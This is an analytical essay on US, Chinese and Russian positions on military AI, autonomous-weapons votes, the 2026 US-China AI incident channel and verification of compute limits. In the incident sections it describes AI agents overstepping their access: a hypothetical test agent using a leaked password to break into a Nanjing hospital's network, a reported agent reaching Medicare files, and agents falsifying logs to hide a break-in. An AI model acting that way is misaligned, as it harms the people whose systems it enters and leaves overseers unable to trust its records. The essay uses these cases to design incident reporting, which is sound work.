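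A ban on these terms would barely constrain the PLA, because hardly any commander would want a weapon that can't be stopped. It would allow a drone that hunts soldiers by itself, as long as an operator could call it back. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a much wider ban, covering every autonomous weapon aimed at people and any whose effects its users can't predict, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

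Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French specialist quoted there, thinks China is being ambiguous on purpose. Beijing says it would support a binding agreement once conditions have matured, but doesn't say what those conditions are. A more charitable explanation is that a narrow ban is easier to agree on and governments can widen it later, although China hasn't suggested a wider one in eight years.

### What the PLA writes and buys

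PLA officers expect AI to help them find targets, plan operations and make decisions faster than an enemy can, but they doubt that it works well enough. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed dozens of journal articles in which Chinese defence experts complained of poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own to train a model on. The PLA's newspaper has argued that AI should assist commanders and not replace them.

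These articles are better evidence of Chinese caution than the position papers, because they were mostly meant to persuade colleagues rather than foreign diplomats. The party also has its own reason to be careful, since it has spent years making sure that officers obey it and would not want to hand their decisions to software. But most of the doubts in the journals are about reliability. Officers who distrust AI because it makes mistakes may come to trust it as it makes fewer, and AI has improved a great deal since Bresnick's review.

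The PLA has kept buying AI despite these doubts. CSET counted 2,857 contract notices for AI-related military work in 2023 and 2024, and many of the contracts went to companies and universities outside the traditional arms industry. In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had also displayed a vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology to drive itself on support missions. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and four-legged robots.

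A tender shows what a unit wants, which may differ considerably from what it gets, and a parade shows even less. The PLA also keeps its most sensitive purchases secret. Still, China is clearly funding systems that find targets and advise commanders, and its diplomats have not proposed any limit that would restrict those systems.

### Russia's drones and its case against new rules

Russian diplomats argue that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, so a new treaty is unnecessary. They accept that people should control weapons but hold that each state should decide how. They also want to keep the discussion in the CCW, where decisions require consensus and Russia can therefore block any proposal.

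The legal argument is partly right, because it is already illegal to send a drone that can't tell soldiers from civilians into a town full of civilians. But it is hard for an investigator to establish afterwards who chose the target and whether anyone could have foreseen the mistake. A new agreement could settle this in advance by requiring a named person to approve each attack.

Russia's conduct makes it hard to rely on existing law alone. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region were crimes against humanity. The attacks also pose a problem for the view that human control is the main safeguard, because the drones' pilots were human and could see their victims on video.

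Russian engineers have a practical reason to want autonomy. The pilot of a small attack drone watches its video and steers it by radio, and a jammer can cut that link, often in the last few hundred metres. One solution is to have the pilot choose the target and a small onboard computer lock on to it and fly the final stretch.

Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a newer Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets without a pilot. It also reported finding a computing module made by the American company Nvidia inside the drone. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons, but it had wreckage to examine, so its description of the hardware is probably accurate. The wreckage couldn't show how often Russian crews let the drone choose its own targets. Activists say that armed drones have picked their own targets only in select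 cases so far, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

Russia also avoids jamming by controlling drones through a long optical fibre that unwinds as they fly, which keeps the pilot in charge. This suggests that Russian forces care about getting through jamming and will use autonomy where it is the cheapest way to do so. They would probably resist any rule that took autonomy away in the middle of a war.

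Ukraine has the same problem and has developed similar drones. In 2024 it abstained on a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, as did Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). These democracies presumably abstained because they thought they might need such weapons against Russia. A government's distance from the front seems to affect its support for limits at least as much as its form of government does.

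### Votes and summit declarations

Most of the international record consists of UN resolutions and the declarations of three summits on military AI, held in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, Spain. None of these texts is legally binding. The table's UN vote counts (for, against and abstaining) are from the full General Assembly, except those for 2026, which are from its disarmament committee.

| Date | Text | Result | China | Russia | United States |
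|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Hague summit, call to action | About 60 endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited | Endorsed |
| December 2023 | UN, autonomous weapons | 152–4–11 | Abstained | Against | For |
| September 2024 | Seoul summit, blueprint for action | About 60 endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited | Endorsed |
| December 2024 | UN, autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Abstained | Against | For |
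| December 2024 | UN, military AI | 159–2–5 | For | Against | For |
| December 2025 | UN, autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| December 2025 | UN, military AI | 167–5–5 | For | Against | Against |
| December 2025 | UN, AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| February 2026 | A Coruña summit declaration | 35 of 85 endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
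| October 2026 | UN, autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | Abstained | Against | Against |

Russia voted against all seven UN resolutions. China supported only the two on military AI in general, which committed states to little. The 2025 version set up informal discussions in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained on the resolutions that singled out autonomous weapons or nuclear command, where a later agreement might limit the PLA.

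The United States went from supporting to opposing UN resolutions on military AI after Donald Trump returned to office. American diplomats said that the 2025 resolution risked creating "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects this opposition with Trump's talk of winning a race for dominance in AI. A critic who takes Russia's votes as proof of bad faith would have to draw the same conclusion from American votes.

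The vote on nuclear command shows why that would be a mistake. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) called for human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States voted against it, though they had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to other language in the resolution, which opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. According to *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from the Singaporean school RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained. Nuclear powers dislike other countries telling them how to run their arsenals, whatever they intend to do with AI.

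The 128 members of the CCW had a chance to go further when they met in Geneva in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted rules for weapons that work with little or no human oversight. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted negotiators to finish within a year. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Excélsior had reported before the conference that Russia was using procedure to keep the European Union from using the meeting to denounce the war in Ukraine, so some of the obstruction may have had little to do with autonomous weapons.

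On 21 November the members agreed to work towards an accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules. Beatrice Fihn of the campaign group Lex International called the result "pushing the can down the road for two more years". That seems fair, although a body that works by consensus and includes Russia and the United States was never likely to produce a ban.

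### The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The two governments' written accounts of the meeting agree on both points. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul summit's blueprint, which contained similar language on nuclear weapons.

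The understanding between Biden and Xi is shallow, in Downs and colleagues' terms. It required no change in American policy, since the United States had already promised to keep a human in decisions to use nuclear weapons. It probably required no change from China either. There is no public evidence that the PLA planned to let a computer launch its missiles, and a leader who has concentrated as much power as Xi has is unlikely to delegate that decision.

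It also does not cover the systems that inform the decision. In the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995, Boris Yeltsin kept full control over whether to launch, but he had bad information. If an AI model sorted the radar data and wrongly reported an attack, a president could make the final decision himself and still start a war by mistake. The Pentagon says that China is building a warning system that would let it launch its own missiles before incoming ones land. This would leave Xi only minutes to decide, which would make quick automated analysis more tempting.

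The 2025 UN resolution did cover these systems. China abstained, a year after Xi had accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. One vote is weak evidence of what Beijing intends, but it is consistent with a government that will promise human control over that final decision and doesn't want to discuss the rest of the process.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, suggests adding a promise that neither the United States nor China will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems. His proposal appears in a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection of papers by participants in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue. The promise would be a deeper commitment because both militaries would have something to gain by breaking it in a war.

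### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

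The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to make sure that it "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's statement rather than an agreement between the two men, and it doesn't mention military decisions. Washington had not published its own account by the following day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

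| | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent told it | Trump and Xi, 2026, Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Written statements by both governments | Television interview | State media report |
| What humans should control | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions that involve AI | AI in general |
| What it leaves undefined | AI in warning and command systems | "Involved" and "major" | "Control", and how it applies to weapons |

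Bessent also described the agreement in three ways during the same interview. His first version covered "any military decisions". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

Many warships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically once the crew has switched them on, because a person would be too slow. If the rule requires humans to take part in every military decision, both navies would have to change how they use these guns. Neither military would have to change anything if the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, since generals and presidents already order those. Hundreds of drones could then choose their own targets for a week after a single human order.

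The word "involved" is just as loose. If a system proposes 100 targets in ten minutes and one officer has to approve them all, the officer has six seconds for each, enough to press a button but not to check whether the system has misidentified a school bus as a troop carrier. Sun Chenghao, another contributor to Sisson's collection, writes that in many systems the human role is already "reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight". He argues that governments should have to demonstrate that human control is real. This is encouraging from a Chinese scholar, although he was not speaking for the PLA.

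Bessent may have been speaking loosely on television, and the presidents may have agreed on something more precise in private. Trump said on his return that they had settled on some "joint guardrails". But the White House did not respond to questions about the agreement (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), and by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will also have tariffs to discuss.

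### Has either military changed anything?

Neither military has announced that it cancelled, delayed or redesigned a weapon because of the 2024 or 2026 understanding. The Shenzhen talks took place only two weeks ago, far too recently to have had such an effect. The 2024 understanding is two years old, but it covered a decision that neither side seems to have planned to automate, so there may have been no weapon to change.

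The public plans point towards more autonomy. On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. American policy already requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which allows a weapon to select targets by itself in some circumstances. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress had not passed either when Bessent spoke. Nobody has reported a comparable slowdown in the PLA's purchases or a new restriction on them.

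Outsiders might not notice a change if one happened. Kahl points out that a drone looks much the same with or without AI software, and that software with military uses may also sit in civilian networks. Satellites can photograph the PLA's new uncrewed aircraft, but the images can't show whether a pilot has to approve their shots. The PLA could add or remove that requirement with a software update that wouldn't change how the aircraft look.

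## What the record implies for AI incident channels and limits

Outsiders can't see whether a drone's software requires human approval, so a pledge of human control gives them almost nothing to check. A warning about an AI accident is easier to judge, because the receiving country can compare it with activity on its own networks. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings. Judging by the older agreements, both governments would probably use it for real accidents, provided the messages are routine and sending them protects the sender. Neither would be likely to use it honestly about an operation it had ordered, however well the channel is designed.

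### What the two governments agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the channel before the presidents did. On 21 September he told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety incidents, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Around the same time, he and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two governments' first AI dialogue. They held it as part of the trade talks in New York, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

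The presidents confirmed the plan in Washington a few days later. The Chinese foreign ministry said they agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House described the outcome in similar terms but called the technology "SI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), so the channel rests on brief passages in two separate statements.

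Bessent added in a speech on 10 November that each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Washington and Moscow designed their 2013 cyber link mainly for asking about suspicious activity, and a government asked about such activity has reason to deny it. Reporting one's own accident is closer to announcing a missile launch, which Russia has continued to do during a war.

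He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The legal scholar Gilad Abiri goes further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Most practical questions about the channel are still open. VOA asked Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution about some of them. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, discusses similar questions in a commentary on Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

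| Open question | Suggestions so far |
|---|---|
| Which incidents require a notice? | Unauthorised access by an autonomous agent (Triolo), or serious physical or economic harm (Chan) |
| Who works at each end? | Dedicated technical staff, in existing AI safety bodies or new regulators (Triolo) |
| How soon must a notice arrive? | A fixed deadline, with consequences for ignoring the rules (Yuyuan Tantian) |
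| How does a government learn of an incident? | Domestic rules that make the big AI companies report (Triolo) |

With Triolo's low threshold for notification, staff would handle notices often and stay in practice, but companies would have to disclose many embarrassing failures. Chan's higher threshold might leave the channel unused until a severe incident, much as the cyber link with Moscow went unused for three years. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents are either accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks that use AI. A notification channel can do much more about accidents, because the sender of a deliberate attack already knows about it.

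Yuyuan Tantian's demand for consequences contrasts with Beijing's usual preference for looser arrangements with the US military. The commentary isn't an official position, but it draws on a conversation with someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said time had been very short in September and the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November.

It is not clear whether China and the United States held the next round of their AI talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that they had set it for 27 November. Other accounts expected it around the Shenzhen summit of 18–19 November, so officials may count the presidents' discussion of AI there as the promised exchange. After the summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* still reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the notification mechanism. As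 of early December, neither government seems to have published a result from a separate round or an answer to any of the questions in the table.

### The closest precedents

Governments and researchers have proposed four main kinds of AI arrangement between rivals. Each resembles an earlier arrangement that China or Russia accepted, so their record gives a rough idea of what to expect.

| AI proposal | Closest precedent | How the precedent went | Likely result for AI |
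|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | US-Russian launch notices | Russia kept sending them after suspending New START | Works for accidents that a rival could mistake for attacks |
| Rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles | The 1972 rules at sea and the 2014 US-Chinese memoranda | Worked fairly well with the Soviet navy, less well with the PLA | Works only if both sides want their own vehicles protected |
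| Pledges of human control | The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking | Both sides could dispute what counted as a breach | Easy to sign and very hard to test |
| Limits on training or computing power | INF Treaty and New START | Limits held best where breaches were visible and gained little | Fails without strong checks, because the possible gain is large |

The second proposal dates back to at least 2021, when Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 rules between the American and Soviet navies. China and the United States have already had a small incident of the kind it might cover. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines as the drone's mother ship was about to recover it. China returned the drone five days later.

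Autonomous vehicles would make some parts of an encounter rule easier to follow. A drone won't show off or copy its unit's bad habits, and engineers can program it to keep a fixed distance, whereas captains have argued for decades over what "well clear" means. But if drones always gave way, a Chinese or American captain who knew the minimum distance could force the other country's drone out of an area just by sailing at it. Destroying a drone also kills no one, so crews may take more risks around one, as Russian pilots did over the Black Sea in 2023.

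The pledge of human control has the same weakness as the 2015 hacking pledge. Lawyers can argue over whether a human was "involved", as they could over whether a government "knowingly" supported a theft. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks mentioned the Shenzhen understanding, so there isn't even an agreed text.

### An AI agent in a hospital

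Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or worsen a conflict are still lacking. Chan's example of an accidental attack on a hospital is a good one to work through.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself. Without being told to, the agent finds a leaked password and uses it to log in to the network of a hospital in Nanjing, where the PLA's Eastern Theater Command has its headquarters. The times below are invented and fairly generous to the company.

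| Hour | In Nanjing | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the hospital's network | The test looks normal |
| 3 | The agent changes a setting, and the system for scheduling operations fails | The test still looks normal |
| 4 | Doctors postpone surgery, and technicians search for the cause | Nobody is watching this part of the test |
| 7 | The hospital tells the authorities about an intrusion | Nobody has noticed |
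| 10 | Investigators trace the traffic to rented American servers | An automatic alert flags an outside connection |
| 11 | Security officials search other hospitals for the same intruder | An engineer stops the agent |
| 16 | Senior officials learn of an American intrusion | The company identifies the hospital and calls its lawyers |
| 24 | Beijing considers how to respond | The US government may still know nothing |

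The victim notices an incident first and faces stricter reporting rules. Since November 2025, Chinese regulations have given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident, and most other network operators four hours. The closest American rule for AI companies is a California law that took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident in which an agent delayed some operations might not meet the law's narrow definition. So Beijing could trace a hospital break-in to American servers days before anyone in Washington knew it was an accident.

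The one delay we can measure was much longer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Depending on the exact dates in June and August, that was 72 to 101 days after the agent reached the files and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out.

The first delay happened because the company didn't notice the problem, and only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened it. A legal deadline could have shortened the second, which happened because the company didn't report what it knew. A hotline between governments would have helped with neither, because the American government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. The second delay also involved a close American ally, and a company might hesitate longer before telling a rival government,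 or officials who would tell one.

It is also unclear who would be allowed to send the warning to Beijing. The company could call the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA or the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. Any of them might then have to ask the Treasury, since Bessent leads the dialogue, and the Treasury might want to ask the White House. On the Chinese side, He Lifeng's office would have to find someone who understands hospital networks. If the two governments copied the 48-hour reply time from their defence telephone link, the first conversation could take place on the fourth day.

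A useful first notice could be quite short:

- when the agent got in, and when the company stopped it
- which internet addresses and accounts it used
- what it copied, changed or left behind, as far as the company knows
- whether other copies are still running
- whom the hospital's technicians can call

The sender wouldn't have to disclose how the model works or what the test was for. But explaining how the agent got in would reveal a weakness that the receiver's own hackers could use elsewhere. In China, reports of software flaws can end up with the Ministry of State Security, so the company should warn the maker of the faulty software at the same time.

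### Why the receiver might suspect an attack

The hospital cannot tell an accidental intrusion from an intelligence operation, because spies also rent servers and use leaked passwords. Chinese officials would not dismiss an intruder near a major military headquarters. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, sees no clear way for either government to convince the other that such an intrusion wasn't deliberate.

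The timing of the notice could help a lot. The rule that explained the weakness of Russia's denial in 2016 also applies here:

odds of an attack after the notice = odds before × P(notice if attack) ÷ P(notice if accident)

Suppose Chinese investigators initially consider an attack and an accident equally likely. They believe Washington would send a full notice before anyone complained 80 percent of the time after an accident, but perhaps 5 percent of the time after a deliberate break-in, since the notice reveals the addresses and accounts its hackers were using. If such a notice arrives, their estimate of the probability of an attack should fall from 50 percent to about 6 percent. If Washington sends the notice only after Beijing has complained, it is almost no evidence of an accident, because a guilty government would also call the break-in an accident.

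The percentages are made up, and a clever attacker could give up its access to one hospital to protect its access to ten others, so investigators would be right to keep looking. Still, sending a prompt and detailed notice is one of the few things an innocent sender can do that a guilty one couldn't do without hurting itself, and it only works if the notice arrives before the complaint.

### Designing the channel

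The main reason to use a fixed format, like that of the launch notices, is speed. A first message could be due within 24 hours of the company discovering the incident, with corrections to follow. Early notices will often contain mistakes, so the two governments should agree in advance that an honest correction isn't evidence of a cover-up. Otherwise, lawyers on both sides will hold messages back until every detail is certain.

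The people on duty need permission to send and answer these notices without asking a minister. Without it, they would be of little use in an emergency, like the staff of the US-Chinese defence link, who couldn't connect callers to anyone with authority. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they "reduce the need for presidential intervention in every dispute". A few cases should still go directly to top leaders, such as Sisson's example of an incident that affects nuclear command systems.

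Regular test messages, like those between the Russian and American centres, would mainly show that the equipment works and somebody is awake. A drill based on something like the hospital case would also test whether the officers can find the right company and the right hospital. Some drills should happen without warning, and the two sides should record how long each step takes. The drills would reveal little that is secret, so Beijing and Washington have less reason than usual to refuse them.

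The AI dialogue and its channel are highly vulnerable to politics because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. On 16 November the Trump administration tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips through overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. If the trade talks collapse, the dialogue and its channel could easily end too. Both governments have ended similar exchanges before. In 2022 Beijing cancelled its maritime safety talks in a dispute over Taiwan, and Washington closed its cyber expert group with Moscow.

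The channel would be safer in a technical office that has nothing to do with tariffs, such as each country's computer emergency response team. The agreement could also state that the line stays open when the wider dialogue stops. Neither government could force the other to keep that promise, but closing the line would then require a separate decision that someone would have to defend. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres outlasted Russia's suspension of New START partly because they were still needed for other agreements. Triolo told VOA that he thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

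Finally, the receiver should be able to check as much of the notice as possible for itself. Hospital technicians can search their own records for the addresses and accounts it lists. The sender's records are harder to verify because an agent may have altered them. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models tried to hide their break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by falsifying logs. Companies would have to keep copies of an agent's records where the agent can't reach them.

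They could also include a digital fingerprint of those records in the first notice. This is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. If a dispute arose, the company could show the full records to an expert both sides accept, who would recalculate the code and compare it with the one in the notice. A match would prove that nobody had edited the file since the notice, but not that the file was complete or accurate to begin with.

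### Checking limits on training and computing power

Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Some researchers are working on one anyway. Most of their proposals would limit computing power, because advanced chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

One of the strictest plans came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears advanced AI could wipe out humanity. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. The time a training run takes shows why the group chose such a small cluster:

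time = calculations ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip)

An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training. A thousand of them would reach the limit in 29 days, whereas a hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years. A violator with 60 such clusters could reach it in about a month if it linked them efficiently. Engineers have already trained smaller models on chips in several countries at once.

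The limit would also weaken over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, developers could do with 10²⁴ calculations what had taken eight times as many two years earlier. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and they would fight over each reduction. Developers could also use distillation to get more from a small training run.

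Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a great deal of electricity and cooling, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or serving customers. Under New START, satellite images could similarly show Russian missile silos but not the warheads inside, which inspectors could check. An AI agreement would need some equivalent of those inspectors.

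*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check whether states are complying. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. The aim is that a state could cheat only by defeating all six. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify rules for AI that runs on thousands of advanced chips, but that nobody has yet built or seriously tested most of the technology.

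The location of a chip is one of the easier things to check. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which can't travel faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai can't appear to be in Texas unless somebody has stolen the secret key that identifies it. The method doesn't show what the chip is calculating.

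These checks also require both governments to trust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. Washington would presumably be just as suspicious of monitoring features in Chinese chips, and China is building more of its own. Millions of chips already in use have no such features. Counting the chips in China would also miss any that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that led to the American restrictions of 16 November.

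The earlier record gives little reason for optimism about limits on AI, because both Washington and Beijing think a lead in AI could be extremely valuable. With current verification methods, a cap on training would resemble the ban on biological weapons more than New START, because compliance would be hard to verify. That may change if researchers can turn their designs for verification devices into working hardware, which would take engineers and money but no treaty. American and Chinese laboratories could even try to break each other's prototypes, as long as neither side connected them to its real systems.

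### The case for talking without signing

Some American analysts would go no further than dialogue. The R Street Institute worries that treaties nobody can verify restrain an open society more than a closed one, a concern that applies strongly to a cap on AI training. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He thought China was close enough to the lead in AI to believe it could catch up, but that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks. Trump also objected to regulation, saying at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

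This is a good argument against signing a cap that nobody can check, but not against signing a notification procedure, because a country that reports its accidents gives up no capability. Talks alone also have a bad record. Three years of US-Chinese talks on safety at sea had produced no rules by the time of the 2001 collision. A signature isn't enough either, as the 48-hour reply time on the defence link shows. The text needs to name the officers and set a deadline measured in hours.

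Much of the work doesn't require Beijing's agreement. Congress could order AI companies to report break-ins by their agents within a day, and Australia would benefit as much as China would. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government might move slowly and that California could go first. California can't make a treaty with China, but it could shorten its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and widen its definition of an incident.

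### What a two-country channel would miss

Russia is outside the channel, although its forces already use partly autonomous drones and its hackers have attacked power grids. Criminals in Russia could download a Chinese AI model, run it on their own servers and use it to shut down a hospital in Ohio. Under Bessent's wording, each country reports incidents involving its own models. But Beijing might not know about the attack, and could reasonably say that it stopped being responsible for the model once someone else downloaded it. American investigators who recognised the model might still suspect China.

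Washington could deal with this without bringing Moscow into its arrangement with Beijing. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres still connect the American and Russian governments, which could add an AI incident form to the messages the centres carry. Russia would probably use the form when a misunderstanding could endanger Russia, as it used the centres before firing the Oreshnik at Dnipro. It would be much less likely to admit to anything its military intelligence service had done. The form would be worth having for accidents, provided Washington doesn't treat a lack of reports as proof that there have been no incidents.

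The channel also excludes Australia and any other third country whose networks an American or Chinese agent might enter. The two governments could copy each notice to the affected country's contact in the UN cyber directory, though some states in the directory have failed to answer even a test email.
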